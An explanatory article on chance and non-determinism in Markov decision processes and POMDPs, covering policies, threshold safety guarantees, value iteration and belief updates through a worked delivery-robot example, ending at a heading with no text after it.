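# Chance and non-determinism in decision models: what MDPs and POMDPs capture, and which safety guarantees follow

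## What is the difference between chance and non-determinism?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly and whose actions have partly random results. Richard Bellman introduced MDPs in 1957 with a problem about a factory machine, which Baier, Hermanns and Katoen retell in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*. The machine sometimes makes defective items or breaks down. Both happen at random, with probabilities that may depend on the machine's age. The owner decides when to inspect the machine, repair it and order new parts. Researchers have used the model ever since in operations research, control theory, artificial intelligence and formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove how a system will behave.

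Bellman's machine involves both chance and non-determinism. Breakdowns are a matter of chance because the model assigns them a probability. The decision to inspect is an example of what the literature calls non-determinism, since the owner may inspect today or wait, and the model doesn't specify how often the owner does either. The distinction matters for safety because a disaster has a definite probability only if every step leading to it has one. Later models also hide facts from the agent, as the partially observable MDP (POMDP) does, or leave parts of the environment without exact probabilities.

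### A die and an unpriced choice

A fair die lands on each face with probability 1/6, so two sixes in a row have probability 1/36 and the average roll is 3.5. If a stranger instead places the die with a face of their choice up, the possible outcomes are the same, but they no longer have probabilities, so we cannot say how likely a six is. Assigning 1/6 to each face would be a mistake, because the stranger may choose a six every time.

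A step whose possible outcomes have given probabilities is a stochastic transition. Non-determinism means that several continuations are possible, with no probabilities attached, and that some chooser must settle which one happens. (Programmers often call a program that flips coins "non-deterministic". In the terms used here that program is stochastic.)

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because they know the distribution of outcomes across many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot measure. Planning researchers still call uncertainty Knightian when a model lists the possible outcomes but gives them no probabilities.

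### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by a short route or a long one. The chance of a collision depends on the route, and on the short route it also depends on whether a pedestrian is there.

| Collision probability | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Long route | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The robot's operator will accept a collision probability of at most 0.1 per trip. The long route just meets that limit. The short route's collision probability is well below the limit when the path is empty, but three times the limit when it is occupied.

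The robot's choice of route is non-determinism. Whether a collision follows, given the route and the pedestrian, is chance. The pedestrian's presence is chance if we have a probability for it, and non-determinism if we don't. In robotics, we often don't have one. Yu, Li and colleagues note in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* that statistical methods can put probabilities on the noise in a robot's sensors and motors, while unquantifiable uncertainty often comes from unpredictable human behaviour.

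### Models with choice, with chance, and with both

A transition system represents choice only. It consists of a set of states, an initial state and, for each state, a list of the states that may come next. In the robot's problem, either route from the initial state may lead to "arrived" or to "collided". Without probabilities, the two routes look identical, since a collision is possible on both.

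A Markov chain has chance but no non-determinism, because each state has a single probability distribution over next states and there are no choices to make. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give an example with three states, which can be read as start, attempt and success. The start always leads to an attempt. An attempt leads to success with probability 0.3 and back to the start with probability 0.7. After a success, the system stays put or returns to the start, with probability 0.5 each. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so start–attempt–success–start has probability 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of eventually succeeding is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7² × 0.3 + …, which equals 1.

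An MDP has both chance and non-determinism. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states *S*, an initial state *s*₀, a finite set of actions, and a transition function *P*, where *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that taking an available action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The choice of action is non-deterministic because the model assigns it no probability. Once an action is chosen, the next state is drawn at random from the distribution for that state and action. Many versions also attach rewards to actions, which define what the agent is trying to achieve but don't affect the distinction between chance and choice.

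Transition systems and Markov chains are special cases of MDPs. An MDP is a transition system if every action leads to a single certain state, which removes chance, and a Markov chain if every state offers only one action, which removes choice. *A Companion of "Relating Strong Behavioral Equivalences for Processes with Nondeterminism and Probabilities"* (2013) describes these special cases for a closely related model.

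### What a policy does

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has seen. In an MDP the agent sees the state, so a policy π maps the history of states and actions so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. This means a policy can randomise and use memory. A policy is memoryless if it looks only at the current state, and deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that some authors call a policy a "scheduler" or "strategy". Forejt and colleagues call it an "adversary", which can confuse newcomers because the definition doesn't require hostility.

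Fix a policy and the MDP turns into a Markov chain. If the history so far is *h* and its last state is *s*, the probability of moving next to *s*′ is

Σₐ π(*h*)(*a*) × *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′),

that is, the probability that the policy picks *a*, times the probability that *a* leads to *s*′, summed over all actions. Every step now has a number. The states of the new chain are in general whole histories, because the policy may behave differently on a second visit to the same place. For a memoryless policy the original states are enough.

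Paths through an MDP have probabilities only once a policy has settled the choices. In a second example from Forejt and colleagues, a system has to finish a task and can use either a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts, or a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails completely. The probability of complete failure is 0 under a policy that always uses the safe procedure and 0.5 under one that always uses the risky procedure. A policy that uses the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first attempt, and only the safe one after that, fails with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Without choosing a policy, one can still ask for the lowest and highest failure probabilities that any policy produces, here 0 and 0.5. Much of the verification of MDPs consists of computing those two extremes.

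### Safety specifications and threshold guarantees

A safety specification defines a set of bad states that the agent must avoid. For the robot, the only bad state is "collided". Heck and colleagues distinguish absolute safety, where the agent never reaches a bad state, from probabilistic safety, where the probability of reaching one is at most an acceptable level. They add that absolute safety is unachievable in many settings. The robot's is one, because both routes carry some risk and it cannot stay at home.

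That leaves the probabilistic version. A threshold guarantee is a proof that the probability of reaching a bad state is at most a stated number λ:

Pr(the agent ever reaches a bad state) ≤ λ.

The guarantee depends on the policy because the probability does. If the most dangerous policy stays at or below the limit λ, the guarantee covers every policy, including any that nobody has inspected. If the safest policy exceeds λ, no policy can meet the specification. Otherwise, only some policies meet it, and someone has to check the one in use. In every case the proof is about the model, and it holds for the real yard or street only as far as the model's numbers are right.

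To apply this to the robot, suppose that the pedestrian is present with known probability *q* and that the robot cannot tell before choosing. The risk of the short route is then a weighted average:

0.3*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.05 + 0.25*q*.

At *q* = 0.1 the short route's risk is 0.075, below the limit of 0.1. The long route's risk is 0.1 for every *q*. A policy that mixes the two has a risk between 0.075 and 0.1, so at *q* = 0.1 the threshold guarantee holds for every policy. The short route stays within the limit up to *q* = 0.2. At *q* = 0.3 its risk is 0.125, and a robot that takes it even occasionally exceeds the limit, because the long route's risk is already at the limit and can't offset the excess.

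The risk of 0.075 is an average over trips with and without a pedestrian. When a pedestrian is present, the short route still carries a risk of 0.3. The specification as written permits this, but a different one might protect the pedestrian better.

If *q* is unknown, because nobody has counted pedestrians or the counts come from another street, we can say only that the short route's risk lies between 0.05 and 0.3. The midpoint, 0.175, has no special standing, because it assumes *q* = 0.5, which is different from assuming no probability. Since the range extends above the threshold of 0.1, we can't guarantee that a policy that takes the short route meets the threshold, even though the route may be acceptable.

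### Why aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are a different distinction

Machine learning distinguishes between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which resembles the distinction between chance and non-determinism. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains that "aleatoric" literally means "relating to chance" and "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge". On the usual account, aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that no realistic amount of further knowledge would remove, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce. However, a model need not represent aleatoric uncertainty as probabilities and epistemic uncertainty as non-determinism.

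Ignorance can enter a model as either non-determinism or chance. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) give the example of an autonomous car whose mass, which affects its acceleration, is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Without information about which values are likelier, they argue, there is no logical justification for reasoning about the mass with probabilities, so the model should use only the interval. If likelihoods are available, the model can include a probability distribution over the possible masses, called a prior, and treat the mass as a random quantity. The engineer doesn't know the true mass in either case, but only the second model assigns probabilities to its possible values.

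The robot's pedestrian is a similar case. When the robot sets off, the pedestrian is either there or not, so the robot's uncertainty is ignorance of a fact. If we have a value for *q*, we can include that ignorance in the risk calculation exactly as we would a coin toss, but otherwise we can only list the two possibilities. The robot's own choice of route is also non-determinism, although it need not involve any ignorance.

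The aleatoric–epistemic distinction also has problems. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers use each term for several different mathematical quantities, and that two concepts are too few for what the field needs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the idea that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data removes. It proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and does not shrink however much data one collects from the setting where the system operates, yet vanishes after a single observation of a different kind. Uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is present today is close to this. If presence varies independently from day to day, one can estimate *q* precisely from a thousand records of past trips but still not know whether somebody is on the path now, which one look would reveal.

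Assessing a safety claim therefore requires checking whether the model contains a probability and where that probability came from. There is a reasonable argument for always supplying one. Without a prior, a cautious planner has to treat the short route as if its risk were 0.3 and will never take it, even if only one pedestrian a month uses the street. In *9.5.3 Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, a section of a planning textbook, LaValle warns that such worst-case reasoning can recommend decisions that seem absurd for the intended application, because it gives no weight to the possibility of doing better than the worst case. Knight himself observed that people facing a single decision turn their opinions into odds anyway.

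The argument against using a prior is that the resulting guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. An engineer who guesses *q* = 0.1 will certify the short route at a risk of 0.075. If the true value is 0.4, the risk is 0.15, which is 1.5 times the limit, and the proof would not reveal the error. For a safety guarantee, this seems a more serious problem than over-caution, which only wastes time.

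A model can also use partial information about *q*, such as an upper bound. Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros show in *Planning under Risk and Knightian Uncertainty* that planning with probabilities and planning with only a set of possible outcomes are two ends of a continuum. If the engineer can justify only the claim that *q* is at most 0.2, the short route's risk lies between 0.05 and 0.1, and the threshold guarantee holds for both routes even though the exact probability of a pedestrian is unknown.

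## Where is the non-determinism in a Markov decision process?

All of the non-determinism in an MDP lies in the choice of action, since chance determines the rest. The definition leaves open who or what makes that choice. According to Forejt and colleagues, it can represent a controller's decisions, the unknown behaviour of an environment, the order in which parallel processes take their steps, or details that the modeller left out. The mathematics is the same in each case, but we want to know how good the best policy is when we control the choice, and need to know how bad the worst one is when we don't.

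### The controller's reading and the verifier's reading

In planning and reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the actions. Its designer looks for a policy with the highest expected return, which Badings and colleagues define as the sum of the rewards, possibly with later rewards counting for less. The goal can also be to complete a task. In *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020) start from an MDP and a formal description of a robot's task, and compute the policy most likely to complete it. Bad policies for the same MDP don't matter here because nobody will use them.

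In the verification of randomised programs and protocols, the environment usually determines the non-deterministic choices. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a protocol by Aspnes and Herlihy in which several processes have to agree on one of two outcomes. The processes repeatedly flip coins and change a shared counter accordingly, until they all agree. The coin flips are chance, while the order in which the processes get to the counter is non-determinism, since the protocol's designer has no information about it. A "policy" for this MDP is one way the timing might turn out, and the protocol has to work for all of them. The paper also describes a scheduling problem where the choice is which job to run on which processor, and the purpose of the analysis is to find a good assignment to impose on the real system.

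Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define the two problems side by side. For a set of bad states *B* and a limit λ, they come to this:

- Verification: show that Pr(reach *B*) ≤ λ under every policy.
- Synthesis: find one policy under which Pr(reach *B*) ≤ λ.

The first problem, whether the system is safe under every policy, can be settled by checking the most dangerous policy, and the second, whether some policy is safe, by checking the safest. Norman, Parker and Zou call these problems dual in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*. Someone who comes from reinforcement learning may find the first problem absurd, since the policies include driving into walls and hardly any interesting robot is safe under all of them. The problem makes sense when the policy describes what the network or the weather does,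 rather than what the robot does.

### Concurrent Markov chains and probabilistic automata

The verifier's reading of non-determinism grew out of work on concurrent programs. When two processes run at the same time, their relative speeds are generally unknown, so nobody can predict which will finish a step first. The order can matter a great deal because one process may block the other. Randomised algorithms can solve some coordination problems that deterministic ones cannot, and once programmers began to use them, correctness proofs had to account for coin flips as well as unknown timing.

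Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, modelled such programs as concurrent Markov chains, which Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) define formally in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*. Each state is either randomising, where the next state is drawn from a given probability distribution, or non-deterministic, where a scheduler picks the next state, possibly based on the full history. If two processes are each about to flip a coin, the scheduler picks one of them at a non-deterministic state, and that process then flips its coin at a randomising state. An MDP combines these two steps by using a single state with one action per process. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis count a program as correct if it meets its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler.

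*Modeling and Verification of Randomized Distributed Real-Time Systems*, Segala's 1995 doctoral thesis, developed the probabilistic automaton, a related model that also keeps chance and choice apart but is slightly more general than an MDP. In the form that most verification researchers use, a state may offer several distributions under the same action name, whereas an MDP allows only one. This helps engineers build large models from components that synchronise on shared action names. It makes no difference to the probability of reaching a bad state in a finished model, because giving each distribution its own name produces an ordinary MDP.

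Segala also sought proofs that a good property holds with probability at least *p* however the scheduler acts, where *p* can be any probability. Most earlier proofs had covered only *p* = 1. If the property is "never reaches a bad state" and *p* is 1 − λ, such a proof gives a threshold guarantee against an uncontrolled environment. No proof can guarantee that a process will finish if the scheduler is free to never let it move, so Segala allows proofs to assume restrictions on the scheduler, such as fair scheduling.

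Segala treats the scheduler as malicious, even though real networks are not, because a proof that covers every scheduler doesn't require anyone to identify the worst one. Segala argues that designers are bad at guessing the worst case. They tend to write "now the worst thing that can happen is the following", and then describe only the worst case they have thought of. Segala traces two errors to arguments of this kind. Aggarwal found one in an algorithm that Aggarwal had designed with Kutten, and Segala reports another in the timing analysis of a published algorithm by Pnueli and Zuck.

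### Equations for the lowest and highest risk

Let *x*(*s*) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching *B* from state *s*. It satisfies the following equations, which belong to the family named after Bellman:

*x*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is in *B*;

*x*(*s*) = 0 if some policy avoids *B* with probability 1 from *s*;

*x*(*s*) = minₐ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *x*(*s*′) for every other state, where *a* ranges over the actions available in *s*.

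In the last line, the sum is the risk of taking action *a* now and behaving as safely as possible afterwards, and the minimum selects the safest action. The equations for the highest probability, *y*(*s*), have a maximum instead of the minimum, and set *y*(*s*) to 0 only where no policy has any chance of reaching *B*.

Forejt and colleagues find the states with value 0 by a search that uses no arithmetic. For the lowest risk, the search starts with the set *B* and repeatedly adds every state in which all available actions have some chance of leading into the set, until there are no more to add. From any state still outside, some policy can stay outside for ever, so the lowest risk there is 0. For the highest risk, the search adds a state if at least one of its actions has some chance of leading into the set. The search depends only on which transitions are possible, so a risk of exactly zero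 remains correct even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, as long as the engineer has not overlooked a possible transition.

The search matters because the last equation alone may have more than one solution. Suppose an agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or act, which leads to disaster with probability 0.5 and to lasting safety otherwise. For the lowest risk, the equation is *x* = min(*x*, 0.5), and every number from 0 to 0.5 solves it. The correct value is 0, because an agent that waits forever never comes to harm, and a safety specification alone does not require it to get anything done. For the highest risk, the equation is *y* = max(*y*, 0.5). Every number from 0.5 to 1 solves it, and the correct value is the smallest, 0.5. Forejt and colleagues state the general rule that once the zeros are fixed, the equations for the minimum have a single solution, and the maximum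 is the least solution of its own equations.

They also use a less reliable version of the two-procedure task described earlier. The safe procedure now succeeds with probability 0.3, fails completely with probability 0.1 and restarts with probability 0.6. The risky one still succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each, and failure is permanent. Leaving out the start-up step, the lowest probability of failure satisfies

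*x* = min(0.1 + 0.6*x*, 0.5).

The lowest probability of failure is 0.25, which the agent achieves by always using the safe procedure. The highest is 0.5, which results from using the risky procedure at the first attempt. If the specification limits the probability of failure to 0.3, a controller could therefore meet it, but a verifier who has no say over the procedure would have to report that the system can violate it.

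### Value iteration

Most tools solve these equations by value iteration. This method starts with the value 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, substitutes these values into the right-hand side, and repeats the substitution with the results. In the example, the lowest failure probability is 0.1 after the first round, then 0.16, 0.196 and 0.2176, and it continues to rise towards 0.25. The value after *n* rounds is the lowest probability of failing within *n* attempts.

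Since the values only approach the answer, the program needs a stopping rule. Commonly, it stops when a round changes no value by more than a small ε. Forejt and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee a result within ε of the exact value. When they computed the highest probability of success in the same example with ε = 0.001, the program stopped after 23 rounds at 0.74849. The exact value is 0.75, so the error was about 1.5ε.

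An error like that understates the probability, because value iteration starts from zero. This is cautious when computing the chance of success, but it makes a disaster look less likely than it is. The error can be large. Suppose a machine at each step breaks with probability 0.0001, retires safely with probability 0.0001, and otherwise carries on. It eventually breaks with probability 0.5. The first round of value iteration changes its value from 0 to 0.0001, which is less than 0.001, so the program stops and reports a risk of 0.0001. Hensel and colleagues therefore describe standard value iteration as strictly speaking unsound. Storm, their verification program, includes methods that prevent it from stopping too early, and can also calculate with exact fractions. Anyone who relies on a computed threshold guarantee should find out which method produced it.

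### Why the best and worst policies need no memory

A policy's choice of action can depend on the whole history and can be random, so even a small MDP has infinitely many policies. For reachability, the memoryless deterministic policies are enough to find the lowest and highest risk, because at least one of them attains each.

If two histories end in the same state *s*, the transition probabilities from *s* onwards are the same after both. Any continuation therefore works equally well after either history, so the agent gains nothing by remembering which one occurred. Randomising doesn't help either. An agent that randomises between an action with risk 0.2 and one with risk 0.4 has a risk somewhere between the two, so always taking the first is at least as safe. The same reasoning applies to the highest risk, with the comparison reversed.

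Choosing an action that attains the minimum in each state gives the safest policy. The same method with the maximum can fail to give the most dangerous policy. In the example with waiting, both actions attain the maximum of 0.5, but a policy that waits forever never reaches the bad state. Forejt and colleagues avoid this problem by changing a state's action during value iteration only when the new action is strictly better.

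This result lets a computer check whether a claim holds under every policy. One of the four-state examples in Forejt and colleagues has only eight memoryless deterministic policies, since three of its states offer two actions each. If the most dangerous of the eight has a risk of 0.1, no other policy has a higher risk, even one with a perfect memory or a large neural network. Realistic models have far too many memoryless deterministic policies to check one by one, but solving the equations gives the highest and lowest risks without listing the policies.

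Memory becomes useful when the specification refers to the past. Suppose a robot has to visit a charging station and then a loading bay. At a crossroads, the correct turn depends on whether it has already charged, which its position does not reveal. Researchers write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary true-or-false statements. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that the best policies for LTL are still deterministic but need a finite memory. The standard method translates the formula into an automaton that records progress, and combines its state with that of the MDP. In the combined model, the robot's state includes whether it has charged, and the problem is again one of reachability.

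### What the calculations cost

Reachability probabilities can be computed exactly by linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The linear program for the highest risk minimises the sum of all *y*(*s*), subject to *y*(*s*) being at least the risk of each action. In the task example, this means minimising *y* subject to *y* ≥ 0.5 and *y* ≥ 0.1 + 0.6*y*, which gives 0.5 as before. Linear programs have polynomial-time algorithms, so the time needed to solve an MDP for reachability grows at most as a fixed power of its size.

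Until recently, "size" had to include the number of digits in the probabilities, because the older algorithms could need more arithmetic operations when the input numbers took more bits to write down (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, one of several AI-driven results on linear programming that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The number of operations for exact MDP reachability can therefore be bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions alone.

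A method with a good worst-case bound can still be slow in practice. Forejt and colleagues left linear programming out of their benchmarks because it did not scale to models with hundreds of thousands of states. Value iteration did scale, but it was sometimes slow. On a consensus protocol with 166,016 states, it took 70,681 rounds and about six minutes.

Checking temporal logic formulas takes far longer. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that checking an LTL formula on a concurrent Markov chain takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. (The function 2^(2^*n*) exceeds four billion at *n* = 5.) For an ordinary Markov chain, their algorithm is only singly exponential in the formula, so the scheduler's choices account for the second exponential. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton. The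 automaton may be non-deterministic, with the correct transition depending on later events. Those events are random and can't be known in advance, so the automaton has to be made deterministic, which can add another exponential.

The time grows only as the square of the program's size, and Courcoubetis and Yannakakis point out that programs tend to be long and specifications short, so this result is less discouraging than it sounds. Some specifications, such as "never collide", can be checked without an automaton.

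### One MDP, two choosers

The robot with two routes seems to need both readings at once. The robot's route is the controller's kind of choice, and if nobody has a probability for the pedestrian being there, the pedestrian's presence is the verifier's kind. The definition allows an engineer to put both into one MDP. The actions are "short route" and "long route" in the first state, and "pedestrian present" and "pedestrian absent" in the next. The probability of a collision is then 0.3 on the short route if the pedestrian is present, 0.05 if the pedestrian is absent, and 0.1 on the long route in either case.

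The lowest risk in this MDP is 0.05, under a policy that takes the short route and keeps the pedestrian away from it. The robot can choose the route but can't control the pedestrian. The highest risk is 0.3, under a policy that takes the short route and puts the pedestrian on it. A cautious engineer would assume the worst about the pedestrian, but this policy also chooses the robot's route to maximize the risk of a crash.

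The operator wants the best route against the worst pedestrian:

min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1.

The first number is the short route's risk with the pedestrian present, and the second is the long route's risk. The long route's risk does not depend on the pedestrian, so that route always meets the operator's limit of 0.1. Neither the minimum nor the maximum risk in the MDP shows this. An engineer who looked only at the minimum would think the short route easily meets the limit, and one who looked only at the maximum might reject the robot.

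The equations for an MDP take either a minimum at every state or a maximum at every state. An MDP can therefore represent any number of people and machines, but only if they all share one objective. For example, one minimum covers both a robot and an automatic gate if they answer to the same operator. Segala's thesis allows a single automaton to contain the choices of the scheduler, the environment and a programmer who has yet to fill in the details, but the proof has to hold for all of these choices, which treats even the programmer as an adversary. Kwiatkowska and colleagues conclude that MDPs cannot faithfully represent several players who each pursue their own goals.

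An engineer can still get the right number out of MDPs by first fixing how either the pedestrian or the robot chooses. If the pedestrian has a known probability *q*, only the robot has a choice left, and the short route's risk is 0.05 + 0.25*q*, as before. If *q* is unknown, the engineer can fix the robot's policy instead, so that only the pedestrian has a choice. The highest risk is then 0.3 for the short route and 0.1 for the long one, so the engineer picks the long route. This works well when there is only one policy to check, such as one the robot has already learned. It soon becomes impractical for finding a policy, because each candidate needs a separate MDP, and a robot with thirty junctions and two exits at each has more than a billion memoryless deterministic policies. To search them all at once, the equations must take a minimum at the robot's states and a maximum at the pedestrian's,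 which turns the MDP into a stochastic game.

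## What does a POMDP add, and what does it leave out?

An MDP assumes that the agent always sees the current state. Real robots rarely do, since a camera can miss a pedestrian and two corridors can look alike. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption and keeps the rest. The next state is still random, with known probabilities, but the agent receives only observations that depend on the state. Karl Johan Åström described such models in 1965, and AI researchers later adopted them for problems such as robot navigation.

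A POMDP restricts what the agent's choice may depend on. It gives the environment no choices of its own, so everything outside the agent is still modeled as chance.

### The definition

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) adds a finite set of observations and an observation function *O* to an MDP, where *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability that the agent observes *o* after action *a* has led to state *s*′. At each step the agent picks an action, the next state is drawn at random from *P*, and the agent sees an observation drawn at random from *O* instead of the state itself.

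A policy for a POMDP maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues carry over the other definitions from MDPs unchanged, adding only the rule that a policy must assign the same distribution to histories that look the same to the agent. States with the same observation must also offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could tell them apart by their available actions.

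### How the agent updates its belief

The agent can't see the state, but it can work out how likely each state is. Its belief *b* is the probability distribution over states, given the actions and observations so far. Suppose the agent holds belief *b*, takes action *a* and observes *o*. Before the observation, the probability of having landed in *s*′ is

Σₛ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *b*(*s*).

The observation makes some of these states more plausible than others, so the agent multiplies each probability by *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*). The products no longer add up to 1. Their sum is Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*), the probability of seeing *o* at all, and dividing by it gives the new belief:

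*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*).

The belief update is Bayes' rule applied once per step. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with four squares in a row, numbered from west to east, where square 3 is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it gets there, but the other three squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, and a move into a wall has no effect. The agent starts with belief 1/3 in each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, the probabilities of the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It does not see the goal, which rules out square 3, and dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the belief in square 4 rises to 0.736.

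The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. Two agents with the same belief therefore face the same prospects, even if their histories differ.

### The robot gets a sensor

Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that sounds an alarm with probability 0.8 if the pedestrian is present and 0.2 if not. The pedestrian is present with probability *q* = 0.1. There are four possible situations:

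| Probability | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| No pedestrian | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The alarm sounds with probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. After an alarm, the belief that a pedestrian is present is 0.08/0.26 = 0.31. This is below one half because pedestrians are rare enough that false alarms outnumber true ones. Without an alarm, the belief is 0.02/0.74 = 0.027.

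The short route's risk is 0.05 + 0.25*b*, where *b* is the belief in a pedestrian. After an alarm this is 0.127, so the robot does better on the long route, where the risk is 0.1. Without an alarm it is 0.057, so the robot takes the short route. The overall risk is

0.26 × 0.1 + 0.74 × 0.057 = 0.068.

A robot with perfect sight would take the long route when the pedestrian is there and the short route otherwise, with a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055. A robot with no sensor takes the short route every time, with a risk of 0.075. The sensor therefore provides about a third of the risk reduction that perfect sight would.

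The sensor also helps the pedestrian more than the average suggests. When a pedestrian is present, the robot without a sensor has a collision probability of 0.3. With the sensor, it takes the long route in 80% of these cases, and the probability drops to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14.

A sensor is useful only if its readings can change the decision. The two routes are equally risky at a belief of 0.2, and at *q* = 0.1 the two possible readings put the belief on opposite sides of 0.2. If *q* were 0.01, an alarm would raise the belief only to 0.04. The robot would take the short route whatever the reading, so the sensor would not affect its safety.

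### The belief MDP

Since the belief sums up the history, the agent can treat it as the state. This gives the belief MDP, which has beliefs as states and the same actions as the POMDP. From belief *b*, action *a* leads with probability Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*) to the belief that the update rule gives for observation *o*. The robot's belief starts at 0.1, and the first reading moves it to 0.31 with probability 0.26 or to 0.027 with probability 0.74. The agent always knows its own belief, so this model has no hidden state. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an optimal policy for the belief MDP, combined with correct updating, is optimal for the POMDP.

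Ordinary value iteration stores one number per state, which is impossible when the states are beliefs, because there are infinitely many of them. Even with only two hidden states, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1.

This difficulty can be avoided when the agent has a fixed number of steps left. A plan for those steps is a tree that names a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. A tree's expected result is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief, so its graph against the belief is a straight line (or a flat surface if there are more than two states). The best achievable result at each belief lies on whichever line is best there. With one decision left, the robot has two such lines, 0.05 + 0.25*b* for the short route and 0.1 for the long one. The short route has the lower risk when *b* is below 0.2, and the long route does when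 *b* is above 0.2.

The number of trees grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 trees for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Most are never the best choice at any belief. Kaelbling and colleagues designed an algorithm that avoids building many of these, but it can still take exponential time on some problems.

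### Hidden state is not non-determinism

After an alarm, the robot cannot tell whether a pedestrian is present. The POMDP assigns a probability to each possibility, with a probability of 0.31 that a pedestrian is there. Chance determined which possibility is true before the robot set off. People often mistake this uncertainty for non-determinism because two possibilities are open.

We can test this by fixing the policy. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, define a policy as turning a POMDP into a Markov chain, just as it does an MDP. Every event then has a single probability. The robot that obeys its sensor has a risk of exactly 0.068. If the pedestrian's presence were non-deterministic, we could say only that the risk is 0.06 if the pedestrian is absent and 0.14 if the pedestrian is present.

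Badings and colleagues treat partial observability, adversarial behaviour and sets of probabilities as separate extensions of the MDP. A modeller can add any of them without the others.

Confusing hidden state with non-determinism can lead to two opposite mistakes. An engineer who treats the hidden pedestrian as an opponent's choice will send the robot the long way on every trip, because a pedestrian may be present even when the sensor is silent. The risk is then 0.1 instead of 0.068. The other mistake, which seems worse for safety, is to assume that a POMDP covers whatever pedestrians do because it was chosen to handle their unpredictability. It covers only pedestrians who appear with probability 0.1 in front of a sensor with the stated error rates. If *q* is unknown, the belief update has no starting point, and the model needs a second player or a set of probabilities.

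The belief is only as accurate as the model, just as a guarantee that rests on a guessed prior is only as reliable as that prior. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief the agent's subjective probability, and point out that it matches the true frequencies because the agent computes it from a correct model.

### What hiding the state does to a guarantee

Every policy for a POMDP is also a policy for the MDP underneath, one that happens to ignore part of the state. The reverse is false. Hiding the state removes policies and adds none, so the lowest achievable risk can only rise and the highest can only fall. At *q* = 0.1 the robot's figures are:

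| What the robot sees | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | 0.055 | 0.12 |
| The sensor reading | 0.068 | 0.107 |
| Nothing | 0.075 | 0.1 |

The highest risk in the first row comes from a perverse policy that takes the short route only when somebody is on it, which a robot without sight can't follow.

This helps a verifier because a threshold guarantee that holds for every policy of the underlying MDP also holds for every policy of the POMDP, and the MDP is comparatively easy to check. A guarantee that fails on the MDP may still hold on the POMDP. For example, some policies of the sighted robot break the operator's limit of 0.1, but no policy of the blind robot does. The MDP helps a designer less, because the policy that achieves 0.055 depends on seeing the pedestrian, so the blind robot can't use it.

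### Why policies need memory or randomness

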